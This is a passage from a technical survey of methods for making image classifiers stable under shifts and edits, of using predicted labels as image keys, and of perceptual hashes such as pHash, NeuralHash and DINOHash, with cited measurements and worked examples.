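For example, the row (3, 9, 4, 1, 2, 8) splits into the grids (3, 4, 2) and (9, 1, 8). A cyclic shift by one position gives (8, 3, 9, 4, 1, 2), which splits into (8, 9, 1) and (3, 4, 2). Ordinary sampling keeps the first grid both times, so its output changes from (3, 4, 2) to (8, 9, 1). Adaptive sampling keeps (9, 1, 8) before the shift and (8, 9, 1) after it, which are the same values in the same cyclic order.

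A ReLU acts the same way on these two outputs, so nothing later in the network can amplify a difference between them. Global pooling then gives the same result for both. This holds for any weights, so the network is shift-invariant even before training.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained without shifted images had a consistency of 80.4% under cyclic shifts. Blurring raised this to 87.9%. Adaptive sampling raised it to 100% and also raised accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. The accuracy gain may not carry over to networks trained with augmentation. On CIFAR-10, networks with and without adaptive sampling were about equally accurate once both had trained on shifted images.

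Adaptive sampling also kept consistency at 100% on the upside-down CIFAR-10 images, compared with 89.2% for the blurred network. In principle it fails if two grids have exactly equal sums, which happened with two of 50,000 ImageNet images in one version of the network and ten in another. Comparing the grids increased the time per image by 46%, from 8.15 to 11.88 milliseconds.

*Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) applies the idea to the patches of a vision transformer. The network tries every possible position of the patch grid and uses the one that maximises a score unaffected by shifts. It chooses the windows for attention in the same way. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* proposes a related method, polyphase anchoring.

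These methods choose among whole-pixel grids, so they don't cover half-pixel shifts, which produce in-between values that weren't on any of the original grids.

### Alias-free convolutional networks

Alias-free networks treat pixels as samples of a smooth underlying image and are designed to preserve that image through every layer. *Alias-Free Convnets* applies this to convolutional networks. Each time the network lowers the resolution, it first filters out all detail that the coarser grid can't represent.

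The activation functions need separate treatment because they create new fine detail. The network increases the resolution, applies the activation, filters out the excess detail and returns to the original resolution. It also replaces the usual activation with a polynomial. Squaring a signal can at most double its highest frequency, so a grid with twice the resolution can represent the result. The sharp corner in a ReLU creates frequencies with no upper limit, so no finite increase in resolution is enough. With polynomials, invariance holds even for shifts by a fraction of a pixel, as long as they are cyclic.

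This network is also more stable under realistic shifts. Shifman and Weiss found that random one-pixel shifts changed 1% of its predictions, compared with 3.9% for the small ConvNeXt on which it is based. Its accuracy on the same photographs was 74.9%, against 78.3% for ConvNeXt.

### The Alias-Free ViT

Michaeli and Soudry extended this approach to vision transformers in October 2025. The main obstacle is attention, the step in which patches exchange information. Ordinary attention compares every patch with every other patch and applies softmax to the similarities. Shifting the image by a whole patch only rearranges the similarities, but shifting it by one pixel, a sixteenth of a patch, changes their values, and softmax then distorts them in a way that doesn't correspond to a shift.

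XCiT, the transformer that Michaeli and Soudry started from, uses cross-covariance attention instead. Each patch has a vector of D numbers. The first number of every patch, taken together, forms a coarse picture called a channel, and there are D channels in all. Cross-covariance attention compares channels instead of patches. To compare channels a and b, it multiplies their values at each position and adds up the products:

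Cₐᵦ = Σᵢ Kᵢₐ Qᵢᵦ,

where i runs over the patches, and K and Q are two sets of channels that the network computes as weighted sums of the original ones.

When the image shifts, both channels shift with it. Suppose one channel is 1, 2, 0, 3 and the other is 2, 0, 1, 1. The sum of the products is 2 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 5. After a cyclic shift by one position, the channels are 3, 1, 2, 0 and 1, 2, 0, 1, and the sum is 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 5 again.

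A shift smaller than a patch changes the values themselves but not the sum of their products, provided the channels contain no aliasing. A signal is a sum of waves, and a shift changes the phase of each wave by an amount that depends only on its frequency. By Parseval's theorem, one can compute the sum of products from the waves, multiplying each wave in one channel by the complex conjugate of the matching wave in the other, so the two phase changes cancel.

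The table of sums C is therefore the same before and after the shift, so the weights the network gets by applying softmax to it are the same too. Each output channel is a sum of a third set of channels, multiplied by these weights. Those channels move with the image and the weights don't change, so the output also moves with the image.

Michaeli and Soudry made several other changes to XCiT. They removed the positional information, reduced the resolution in several filtered steps, and filtered the activations as in the convolutional version. They also changed the normalisation to use one scale for the whole layer instead of one per patch. They kept XCiT's usual activation function, GELU, because polynomials lowered the nano version's accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%. Keeping GELU means the network isn't perfectly invariant even to cyclic shifts.

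The table compares three versions of the small XCiT. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images labelled correctly under every whole-pixel cyclic shift of up to six pixels. All figures except the training times are percentages.

| Version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts | Worst-case accuracy | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 69 |
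| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.3 | 98 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.3 | 487 |

The alias-free version is almost as accurate as the ordinary one and much more stable. It also stayed stable with other sets of classes. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, its consistency was 99.6%, compared with 87.4% for the ordinary network. Its accuracy was slightly higher than the ordinary network's after fine-tuning, but 0.7 to 1.9 points lower when Michaeli and Soudry trained both networks from scratch on the smaller datasets.

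In their tests with realistic shifts, both by whole pixels and by sixths of a pixel, the alias-free network had higher worst-case accuracy than the other two versions of XCiT and three other transformers. They plot these results without listing the numbers, so the exact size of its advantage is hard to state.

Training the alias-free network took seven times as long as training the ordinary one on the same eight graphics processors, mainly because it changes resolution repeatedly. The finished network also runs more slowly, though it has no extra weights to store. Polyphase sampling is therefore a better choice when only whole-pixel cyclic shifts matter. The alias-free design makes more sense when sub-pixel movement matters and the extra computing time is acceptable.

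### Averaging over edited copies

People who can't retrain a classifier can still change how they use it. Test-time augmentation runs the classifier on several edited copies of an image and combines the results, usually as in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation* (2024):

f̄(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ f(gᵢ(x)),

where g₁ to gₘ are the edits and f gives the class probabilities.

Suppose a program averages a network's class probabilities over crops at five neighbouring positions, from two pixels left of centre to two pixels right. If the photograph moves by one pixel, four of the five crops stay the same. The average probability of any class can therefore change by at most 0.2, so a class that leads by more than 0.4 remains the top prediction. With a single crop, the probability could change by up to 1. The program has to run the network five times for every image.

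Averaging a classifier's outputs over every whole-pixel cyclic shift of an image would make the result exactly invariant to those shifts, since shifting the image only changes the order of the shifted copies. But this takes 1,024 runs for a 32×32 image and 50,176 for a 224×224 image.

Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) found in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* that averaging can also change many correct labels into wrong ones, even when overall accuracy rises. They got better results by learning how to combine the predictions than by taking a simple average.

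*I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports larger losses on medical images. The study tested four architectures on three datasets, with up to 100 copies per image made by flips, mild rotations and slight colour changes. Averaging improved accuracy in only one of the 12 combinations. On a set of blood-cell images, where the classifiers were over 95% accurate, it lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 points. Anyone considering averaging should first test it on their own images, measuring the flip rate as well as accuracy.

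The copies should also be the same on every run, because new random edits can give the same file a different label. Random smoothing, a related method that averages over noisy copies, can give formal guarantees (see "Guarantees against deliberate changes").

A program can instead choose one standard version of each image and classify only that. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) generates several variations of an image, uses large pretrained models to rank them by how typical they look, and keeps the most typical one. An original and its edited copy get the same label if the program chooses the same version for both, but the ranking doesn't guarantee that it will.

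### Robust Inference by Crop Selection

Shifman and Weiss use the same principle for shifts, with a rule simple enough to analyse. Their method, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, takes an image of n by n pixels and works as follows:

1. Compute a score for every crop of k by k pixels, using a fixed function of the pixels inside the crop.
2. Discard crops at the edge of the range of positions, and any crop that doesn't score higher than all eight of its neighbours.
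3. Choose the remaining crop with the highest score.
4. Run the classifier on that crop only.

The score only has to pick the same piece of the scene after a shift, so it doesn't need to find the object. Shifman and Weiss tested two scores. One multiplies the crop's pixels by fixed random weights, adds up the products and takes the remainder after a division. The other uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to a blob that differs from its surroundings.

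#### Deriving the bound

The crop has n − k + 1 possible positions in each direction. Suppose an adversary can shift the photograph by up to Δ pixels horizontally and vertically. Each shift adds new crops on one side and removes others on the opposite side. Together, the shifted versions contain (n − k + 1 + 2Δ)² different crops, of which (n − k + 1 − 2Δ)² appear in every version.

If the highest-scoring crop of the whole collection is one that appears in every version, the method picks it every time. The classifier then receives exactly the same pixels, so neither the label nor the embedding can change. Shifman and Weiss assume that the highest score is equally likely to fall on any crop. The probability that the adversary fails is then at least

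((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

For a 256-pixel image, a 150-pixel crop and one-pixel shifts, n − k + 1 is 107, and the bound is (105/109)², or about 93%. Leaving out the edge crops, as step 2 requires, changes the bound to (103/107)², which is still about 93%.

For a single random shift of up to Δ pixels, an adversary no longer chooses the direction, and Δ replaces 2Δ in both places in the bound. Its value is then (106/108)², or about 96%.

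The bound is an average over images, so it doesn't guarantee stability for any particular photograph. It also depends on the assumption about where the highest score falls, which may not hold exactly for real images. But true stability can be higher than the bound, because a classifier often gives two different crops the same label.

Under the formula, the bound falls as the crop gets larger. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss of accuracy if the method selects ordinary 224-pixel crops from a 256-pixel image, but this leaves only 33 positions in each direction and reduces the bound to (31/35)², or 78%.

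#### Measured gains and losses

For their main tests, Shifman and Weiss selected 140-pixel crops from 224-pixel images. The bound for these sizes is 91.0% at one pixel and 42.3% at nine. The table shows their results, in percentages, before and after adding crop selection with the Mexican hat score. Every column except accuracy gives worst-case stability under realistic shifts.

| Model | Accuracy | Label, 1 pixel | Label, up to 9 pixels | Nearest neighbour, 1 pixel |
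|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1 → 82.4 | 93.5 → 98.8 | 84.2 → 89.5 | 62.4 → 95.1 |
| ConvNeXt, large | 83.5 → 78.9 | 94.4 → 98.5 | 85.7 → 87.4 | 65.6 → 95.0 |
| ConvNeXt, small | 78.3 → 72.9 | 89.8 → 97.9 | 75.2 → 83.0 | 59.2 → 94.3 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 → 65.8 | 85.4 → 97.8 | 65.3 → 83.2 | 57.0 → 94.6 |

Stability improves most for the nearest neighbour, because most shifts now leave the embedding exactly the same. Labels also become much more stable under one-pixel shifts. For DINOv2, the share of photographs whose label could change under such a shift fell from 6.5% to 1.2%.

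Shifman and Weiss describe the loss of accuracy as about 1%, but some of the losses they report were larger, including 1.7 points for DINOv2 and 5.4 for the small ConvNeXt. A 140-pixel crop contains only 39% of the area of a 224-pixel image, so it often leaves out part of the object or its surroundings. For the large ConvNeXt at nine pixels, stability rose by only 1.7 points while accuracy fell by 4.5.

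The computing cost is low. The program calculates one weighted sum for each of 7,225 crops and then runs the network once.

The method covers only whole-pixel shifts. Other edits change the pixels inside every crop, which can change the crop the method selects. The random score is probably fragile under compression, because taking a remainder can turn a tiny change in the sum into a large change in the score. The Mexican hat score varies more smoothly and should be more stable, but Shifman and Weiss tested only shifts.

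### Why perfect cyclic stability doesn't carry over to realistic shifts

If the available crops include those that wrap around the edge of the image, a whole-pixel cyclic shift leaves the set of crops unchanged, so the program always picks the same one. This method requires no training. With DINOv2, it gave 100% consistency and 83.9% accuracy, compared with 84.1% accuracy without it.

All the proofs of perfect stability rely on the fact that cyclic shifts rearrange an image without adding or removing anything. Realistic shifts do both. If the row from the polyphase example, 3, 9, 4, 1, 2, 8, moves one position to the right, the 8 leaves and a new value, say 5, enters on the left. The row becomes 5, 3, 9, 4, 1, 2. Adaptive sampling now keeps 5, 9, 1, with an average of 5, where it originally kept 9, 1, 8, with an average of 6. In other cases, the grid that lost a value no longer has the largest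 sum, so the layer switches to the other grid and all the sampled values change.

A one-pixel horizontal shift replaces only 0.4% of an image 224 pixels wide, but the effect can spread because filters near the border combine new pixels with old ones and each later layer covers a wider area. Chaman and Dokmanić point out that this can destroy invariance even in a network that never skips positions. The circular padding used in the proofs adds an artificial seam, because filters at one edge also use pixels from the opposite edge.

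Chaman and Dokmanić measured this loss of consistency on CIFAR-10, using ordinary zero padding in the network and random crops from images with a three-pixel black border. ResNet-18 with adaptive sampling was 95.1% consistent, down from 100% under cyclic shifts. The ordinary network was 90.8% consistent, so adaptive sampling still removed almost half of the label changes.

The alias-free convolutional network shows the same pattern. Cyclic shifts don't change its labels, but for 12.3% of Shifman and Weiss's photographs, at least one realistic shift of up to nine pixels did, about half the rate for the small ConvNeXt. A score of 100% under cyclic shifts is therefore a good sign, but finding out how stable the labels of moved or cropped photographs will be requires a test with realistic shifts.

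### Choosing a remedy

The methods address different edits, so it can make sense to combine them, for example by fine-tuning a network for compression and then selecting crops to handle shifts. The combination needs its own test, because fine-tuning may change how well the network works on small crops.

| Can the model be retrained? | Main concern | Remedy | Measured effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
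| Yes, in full | Shifts, on a small budget | Augmentation plus blur before subsampling | VGG on CIFAR-10: consistency from 88.1% to as much as 98.8% | Little extra time; weaker on unfamiliar images |
| Yes, in full | Whole-pixel cyclic shifts | Adaptive polyphase sampling | ResNet-18: consistency from 80.4% to 100% | 46% more time per image; no guarantee for realistic shifts |
| Yes, in full | Sub-pixel and realistic shifts | Alias-free network | Small XCiT: half-pixel consistency from 89.8% to 99.4% | Seven times the training time |
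| Final layers only | Compression, thumbnails | Stability training | JPEG copies within a distance of 0.1: from 76% to 86% | Modest gains under mild compression |
| Yes, by fine-tuning without labels | One known family of edits | Liu and colleagues' two-part loss | CLIP under JPEG: radius from 0.084 to 0.06 | 0.4 points of accuracy; tested only on JPEG |
| No | Realistic shifts of a few pixels | Crop selection | DINOv2: worst-case label stability from 93.5% to 98.8% at one pixel | 1.7 to 5.4 points of accuracy |
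| No | Whole-pixel cyclic shifts | Crop selection with wrapped crops | DINOv2: consistency of 100% | 0.2 points of accuracy |
| No | Edits that the averaged copies imitate | Averaging over a fixed set of copies | Varies; accuracy improved in 1 of 12 medical tests | One run of the network per copy |

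## Using the predicted label as a key

A key has to survive editing and differ between images. Labels from the best classifiers mostly survive small shifts, but 1,000 classes are far too few to give different images different keys. Combining several predictions makes more keys possible, but it also makes an edit more likely to change at least one prediction, and therefore the key.

### How many images a label can tell apart

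An ImageNet label can take 1,000 values, so it carries at most log₂(1,000) ≈ 9.97 bits of information, which it reaches when all labels are equally common. Even then, one random pair of images in 1,000 has the same label. In a collection of a million images, about 500 million of the 500 billion pairs would collide, and looking up a label would return about 1,000 images. A program that removed duplicates by keeping one image per label would keep at most 1,000 of the million. A more stable classifier would have the same problem, because the limit comes from the number of classes.

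Twenty bits are just enough to give each of a million images its own number. Keys computed from the images need more bits because two images can get the same key. If all keys are equally likely, 40-bit keys give an average of 0.45 colliding pairs among a million images.

Real label frequencies are uneven, which causes more collisions. If pₖ is the share of images with label k, the chance that a random pair collides is

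Σₖ pₖ²,

and the average information in a label is

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 labels cover 80% of a collection, the other 900 cover the rest, and labels within each group are equally common. The label then carries 8.0 bits of information, and one pair of images in 155 collides. A collection of a million images has 3.2 billion colliding pairs.

An experiment by Liu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *A Dynamic YOLO-Based Sequence-Matching Model for Efficient Coverless Image Steganography*, shows this unevenness. They ran an object detector, which finds and labels the objects in an image, on random photographs from COCO, a collection with 80 object classes. They labelled each photograph by its clearest large object and discarded photographs without one. A thousand photographs produced only 67 different labels. If all 80 classes were equally common, about 77 would have appeared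 even if only 250 of the photographs had been usable.

### Making the key longer

The table shows the most information that some longer keys could carry with a 1,000-class classifier.

| Key | Maximum bits | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 9.97 | The top class |
| Labels of the image's four quarters | 39.9 | Four top classes |
| Five leading classes, in any order | 42.9 | Which classes are in the top five |
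| Five leading classes, in order | 49.8 | The order of the top five as well |
| Labels from ten classifiers | 99.7 | Ten top classes |

The actual figures are much lower because the parts of a key are correlated. For example, if the leading class is "tabby", the second is likely to be "tiger cat". The order of the leading classes can also change easily. Suppose a classifier gives "tabby" a probability of 0.90 and the next five classes between 0.010 and 0.020 each. A tiny change in the scores can reorder those five without changing the label. Ignoring the order loses 6.9 bits and prevents some of these failures, but the fifth and sixth classes can still change places.

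Labeling regions separately has a similar weakness. Two quarters of a photograph may both show grass, and a quarter that contains half a dog may have no clear label. Shifting the image also moves objects from one quarter to another.

A key made from all 1,000 rounded logits has an enormous number of possible values, but an edit almost always changes it. Suppose the program rounds to multiples of w and an edit moves a logit by a smaller amount δ. If the logit is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, the chance that it crosses a boundary is δ/w. With δ = 0.1 and w = 10, each logit has a 1% chance of changing its rounded value. If the logits behave independently, the chance that all 1,000 rounded values stay the same is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Rounding to multiples of 10 is already so coarse that most logits would probably round to one of a few values.

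The same multiplication applies to any key that needs an exact match. If each of m independent parts has probability q of staying the same after an edit, the whole key stays the same with probability qᵐ. DINOv2's label stayed the same under 97.6% of random one-pixel shifts. A key made of ten independent parts that stable would stay the same only 78% of the time. If the parts tend to change on the same images, the figure could be as high as 97.6%.

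That drawback might be acceptable if every part carried its full 9.97 bits. With four such parts, a million images would have about 0.5 colliding pairs on average, and all four parts would stay the same 91% of the time. But it is difficult to get four unrelated labels from one photograph.

### Why ten classifiers don't give ten times the information

Accurate classifiers assign the same label to most images. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) note in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that the best models exceed 95% accuracy on corrected ImageNet labels. If every image had only one correct label, two such classifiers would agree on at least 90% of images. The corrected labels allow several answers for some images, so actual agreement may be lower.

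If a second classifier agrees with the first on a share a of images, the information it adds is at most

−a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) + (1 − a) log₂ 999.

The first two terms measure the uncertainty about whether the classifiers agree. The third measures the uncertainty about which of the other 999 labels the second classifier gives when they disagree. With a = 0.9, the total is 1.47 bits. Ten classifiers that each agree with the first on 90% of images therefore carry at most 23 bits between them, instead of 99.7. A million images would still have at least 50,000 colliding pairs.

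The limit is loose, because when the second classifier disagrees with the first, it usually picks a similar class rather than any of the other 999. If it always chose among five alternatives when they disagreed, it would add at most 0.70 bits.

Classifiers also tend to fail on the same images, which further increases their agreement. Researchers measure this with error consistency:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e),

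where o is the share of images on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two classifiers with 80% accuracy would have e = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If they are both right on 75% of images and both wrong on 15%, o is 0.90 and κ is 0.69.

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and found generally very high consistency, even between different families of networks. It warns that combining such networks may improve accuracy less than hoped. In *Trivial or impossible* (2021), changing the architecture affected error consistency about as little as random variation in the graphics processor's calculations did. Many ImageNet pictures are so easy or so hard that nearly every network gets the same result.

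Training without labels doesn't remove the overlap in errors either. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) found that supervised and self-supervised models were as consistent with each other as models of the same kind. Changing the training images reduces the overlap more. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared ResNet-50 with a copy trained on Stylized-ImageNet, whose pictures have altered textures. Their errors overlapped less than those of two different architectures trained on ordinary ImageNet. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found that the errors of classifiers built from image generators were closer to people's errors than to those of ordinary classifiers.

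A composite key should therefore combine models with different training data or different tasks, such as an object classifier and a scene classifier. Error consistency is only a rough guide to how many bits a second classifier adds, because two classifiers that are both wrong may still give different labels.

### A hashing benchmark that labels can win

Despite these limits, labels have done very well on tests of image hashing. Supervised hashing trains a program on labelled images to give similar short binary codes to images of the same class. In a typical benchmark, the program receives a query image and ranks the images in a database. A result counts as correct if it has the same class as the query.

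*How Should We Evaluate Supervised Hashing?* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2016) tested an ordinary classifier on these benchmarks. The database stored each image's known class as a number, which takes 10 bits for 1,000 classes. For each query, the program returned all images in the most probable class first, then those in the second most probable, and so on.

If the class probabilities are right, no ranking can do better, because an image's chance of being a correct result depends only on its class. The order of images within a class doesn't matter. These benchmarks use mean average precision (mAP), which is 100% if every correct image comes before every incorrect one. A query scores 100% whenever the classifier gets its class right, so the mAP over the full ranking is at least the classifier's accuracy.

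| Benchmark | Best compared hashing method | Its bits | Its mAP (%) | Class code's bits | Class code's mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, first 1,500 results | Supervised quantization | 128 | 62.0 | 10 | 66.4 |
| CIFAR-10, hand-designed features | Supervised quantization | 128 | 71.2 | 4 | 73.0 |
| CIFAR-10, neural network | Deep supervised hashing | 48 | 62.1 | 4 | 87.0 |

The class code did less well when the database was only partly labelled, because the program had to predict many of the stored classes. With 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, it scored 36.7%, compared with 40.2% for a 64-bit hashing method. Sablayrolles and colleagues then made a 64-bit code from all the class probabilities, which scored 41.8%. The probabilities of the other classes evidently contain useful information that the label omits.

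These benchmarks measure category retrieval, so a program can get a perfect score without being able to recognise any individual photograph. Every tabby in the database can have the same code without lowering the score, and when the query is an edited photograph of a tabby, retrieving the original counts no more than retrieving any other tabby. In the fully labelled tests, the stored codes don't depend on the database images' pixels, so the benchmark can't show whether the codes would stay the same if the images were edited.

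Sablayrolles and colleagues proposed training the hash on 75% of the classes and testing it on the other 25%, so that a program can't score well just by naming classes it was trained on. On ImageNet, ranking images by their probabilities for the training classes gave an mAP of 13.5% on the new classes, and compressing those probabilities to 64 bits reduced it to 11.4%. A retrieved image still counts as correct if it shows the right kind of object, so this test doesn't measure how well a hash identifies a particular image either.

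One network can be better than another at classifying products but worse at matching photographs of the same product. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Purchase*, tested networks for the furniture retailer Wayfair on both tasks, with the matching photographs showing the product in different scenes. An older network fine-tuned for Wayfair got 52.0% of the classes right and ranked the matching product first in 42.1% of cases. An off-the-shelf CLIP network got 62.9% of the classes right but ranked the matching product first in only 27.7% of cases. A larger CLIP network fine-tuned on product images did best on both tasks, with 79.6% and 56.4%.

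### Different images that a network represents alike

Two cats with the same label can still have quite different embeddings, so using the whole embedding as a key avoids many ordinary collisions. Some experiments deliberately look for images that collide even there. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to reduce

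‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖ / ‖g(x₀)‖,

where g gives the embedding, x₀ is a photograph, and x is the image under construction. The result had almost the same embedding as the photograph. People then judged whether it looked more like the photograph or the noise from which it started.

For three networks with standard ImageNet training, people chose the photograph over the noise at most 5.3% of the time, because the image still looked like noise to them. For networks trained to resist small deliberate changes, people chose the photograph 93% to 99.5% of the time. But these networks still have such collisions. Nanda and colleagues repeated the search with an extra term that rewarded a large LPIPS distance from the photograph. By an automatic version of the same comparison, only 14% of the new images for the robust ResNet-50 were closer to the photograph than to the noise.

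In 2023, Feather and colleagues reported similar images, called model metamers, for more than a dozen networks. According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), people sorting these images into 16 classes did little better than chance when the images matched a photograph at a deep layer. Noise is harder to match to several networks at once. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that images made to match several convolutional networks could look natural and recognisable. A key that combines embeddings from several networks may therefore exclude some collisions with meaningless images, but a recognisable image with the same key could still be a different photograph.

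These experiments prove that collisions exist, but not that they are common among real photographs, because the search produces images that no camera would take. For natural images, it is more useful to know which details a classifier keeps. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator to reconstruct small photographs from their logits alone. The reconstructions usually had the right colours, textures and general background, but they often had the wrong number of objects or the wrong positions, and sometimes were mirrored.

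The logits therefore contain much more than the class, but two photographs that differ only in a dog's position may have very similar logits. The reconstructions are not proven collisions, because when Teterwak and colleagues fed them back into the standard network, only 49.3% of those made from correctly labelled photographs got the original label again. The generator may also have caused some of the loss of detail.

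### Hiding messages by choosing photographs

Collisions, where many photographs share a label, are useful in coverless steganography, which hides a message without changing any pixels. The sender and receiver agree on a rule that turns an image into bits, and the sender picks photographs whose bits make up the message. With 512 classes, each label could stand for 9 bits, so a message of 100 8-bit characters would take 89 photographs. The more photographs share a label, the more the sender has to choose from, and the sender can test in advance which ones keep their label after editing.

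The main limitation is capacity, because a rule that reads b bits directly from each image needs at least 2ᵇ photographs to cover every possible value. For 19 bits, that is 524,288 photographs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Image steganography without embedding by carrier secret information for secure communication*, criticise a method of this kind for its small payload and the large image collection it needs.

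Liu, Tan and colleagues report 19 bits per image with only about 200 photographs. Their method works as follows:

1. The sender and receiver share a secret sequence of 10,000 bits and a table that gives each object class a number.
2. The detector keeps objects that cover more than 15% of a photograph, and the program uses the most probable one if its probability exceeds 50%.
3. The number for that object's class determines how to shuffle the secret sequence.
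4. The sender looks for a shuffled sequence that contains the next piece of the message, and sends a photograph of the matching class.
5. The sender also transmits the encrypted position and length of that piece, so that the receiver can find it.

A small image collection is enough because the sender transmits most of the 19 bits separately from the photograph. The 200 photographs produced 50 classes, so the predicted label can carry at most 5.6 bits. A position in a sequence of 10,000 carries up to 13.3 bits, which brings the maximum to 18.9.

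The table gives the percentage of the hidden message that the receiver recovered after edits to the photographs. It also includes an earlier method based on several objects and one based on average pixel values.

| Edit | One object's class | Several objects | Average pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling, factor 3 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 99.6 |
| Gaussian blur, 3 × 3 pixels | 91.6 | 89.6 | 99.8 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.001 | 67.1 | 71.8 | 95.8 |
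| Edge cropping, 20% | 90.2 | 82.0 | 23.2 |
| Centre cropping, 20% | 57.3 | 34.8 | 22.4 |
| Rotation, 10° | 86.7 | 78.4 | 8.0 |
| Rotation, 30° | 61.3 | 63.2 | 1.4 |
| Shift by (80, 50) | 84.4 | 77.0 | 6.0 |

Object classes survive crops, rotations and shifts much better than pixel averages do, but they survive noise and blur less well. Using several objects usually lowers recovery, as expected of a composite key, but the single-object and multi-object methods also use different detectors, which may explain part of the difference.

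Recovery rates around 90% are too low to deliver more than a short message reliably without error correction. If each photograph independently delivers its piece 90.2% of the time, ten photographs deliver a complete 190-bit message only 36% of the time.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Coverless Information Hiding Based on Image Classification*, use the class only to sort photographs into separate collections. A hash of the directions of local image features carries the message.

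### Sorting images and narrowing a search

Online shops use predicted classes in a similar way. *Visual Search at eBay* (Yang, Kale and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that predicts the category of a shopper's photograph, searches only the most probable categories, and ranks the items in them by the Hamming distance between their 4,096-bit hashes and the photograph's. Many items can share a category without harm because the program uses the hashes for the detailed comparison.

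Searching several categories protects against a wrong label. In eBay's test on ImageNet, the classifier's top prediction was correct for 74.3% of images, and its top five included the correct class for 92.1%. Searching one category took 33.5 milliseconds and searching five took 150.6, about 4.5 times as long. Labels can still be wrong when there are only a few broad categories. *Visual Search at Alibaba* (2021) reports 91.0% accuracy with only 14 categories, even after combining a classifier with the categories of similar images.

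Wayfair's newer search engine no longer limits the search to a predicted class. The share of queries with at least one relevant and visually similar item among the first six results rose from 67.0% to 85.3%, as judged by a language model. Wayfair also replaced the embedding network, so the gain can't be credited to dropping the class step alone. The new engine still uses broad categories to organise the results after the search.

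The predicted label can therefore be useful for narrowing a search even though it is poor at identifying a particular image. Suppose a collection of a million images contains the original of an edited photograph, its 1,000 labels are equally common, and edits of this kind preserve the label 97.6% of the time. Searching only under the predicted label leaves about 1,000 candidates and misses the original 2.4% of the time, which may be acceptable if a more exact comparison follows. Without that comparison, about 999 of every 1,000 matches would be wrong.

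Predicted labels are well suited to sorting a photo library by subject or deciding which part of an index to search first, but they are not enough to justify deleting a duplicate, blocking an upload or naming a picture's source. eBay relies on predicted categories for its search, but it finds duplicate listing images, which make up about a third of its images, by comparing MD5 hashes.

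## Comparing labels with perceptual hashes

Perceptual hashes can be much longer than labels and still match after an image is edited, because the match doesn't have to be exact. This makes them much better than labels at finding compressed or resized copies of a particular image. The simplest perceptual hashes fail on mirrored and rotated copies, which often keep the original's label.

### Hashes from coarse patterns of brightness

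pHash shrinks an image, removes its colour and applies the discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns from broad to fine. It keeps the 64 broadest patterns and writes a 1 for each one whose strength is above the median and a 0 for the rest. Compression, blur and resizing mainly affect fine detail, so they change few of these bits.

PDQ, which Meta released in 2019, works in a similar way but keeps 256 bits. It filters the image, reduces it to 64 by 64 brightness values before the transform, and adds a quality score to the code (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*).

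Neither hash matches a mirrored copy to its original, because mirroring reverses the sign of every wave pattern that is antisymmetric about the centre line. Half the patterns are antisymmetric, so about half the bits change, and the mirrored copy's hash differs from the original's as much as an unrelated picture's would. But the bits that change are largely predictable, so a program can search for the mirrored hash as well as the original one.

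### Hashes from embeddings

Apple presented NeuralHash in 2021 as a way to detect known images of child sexual abuse. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues extracted it from a Mac for *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021). A small convolutional network turns a 360 × 360 pixel image into an embedding of 128 numbers. Apple trained the network to produce similar embeddings for an image and an edited copy of it, and different embeddings for different images. NeuralHash then computes 96 weighted sums of the 128 numbers and writes a 1 for each positive sum and a 0 for each negative one.

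Each weighted sum defines a plane in the embedding space, and the bit records which side of the plane the embedding is on. If an edit turns the embedding by θ, a randomly placed plane separates the old and new positions with probability θ/180°. A cosine similarity of 0.957 is an angle of about 17°, so an edit that turns the embedding that far would change about 9 of 96 bits on average.

DINOHash, from Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, replaces the random planes with directions learned from data:

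1. DINOv2, in its base size with 14-pixel patches, turns the image into an embedding of 768 numbers.
2. The program subtracts the average embedding of a training collection, so that each number is centred on zero.
3. Principal component analysis (PCA) combines the 768 numbers into 96 weighted sums. It chooses the sums that vary most across the training images and are uncorrelated with one another.
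4. The program keeps only the sign of each sum, which gives 96 bits, or 12 bytes.

Singhi and colleagues also fine-tune the network to resist deliberate changes (see "Guarantees against deliberate changes").

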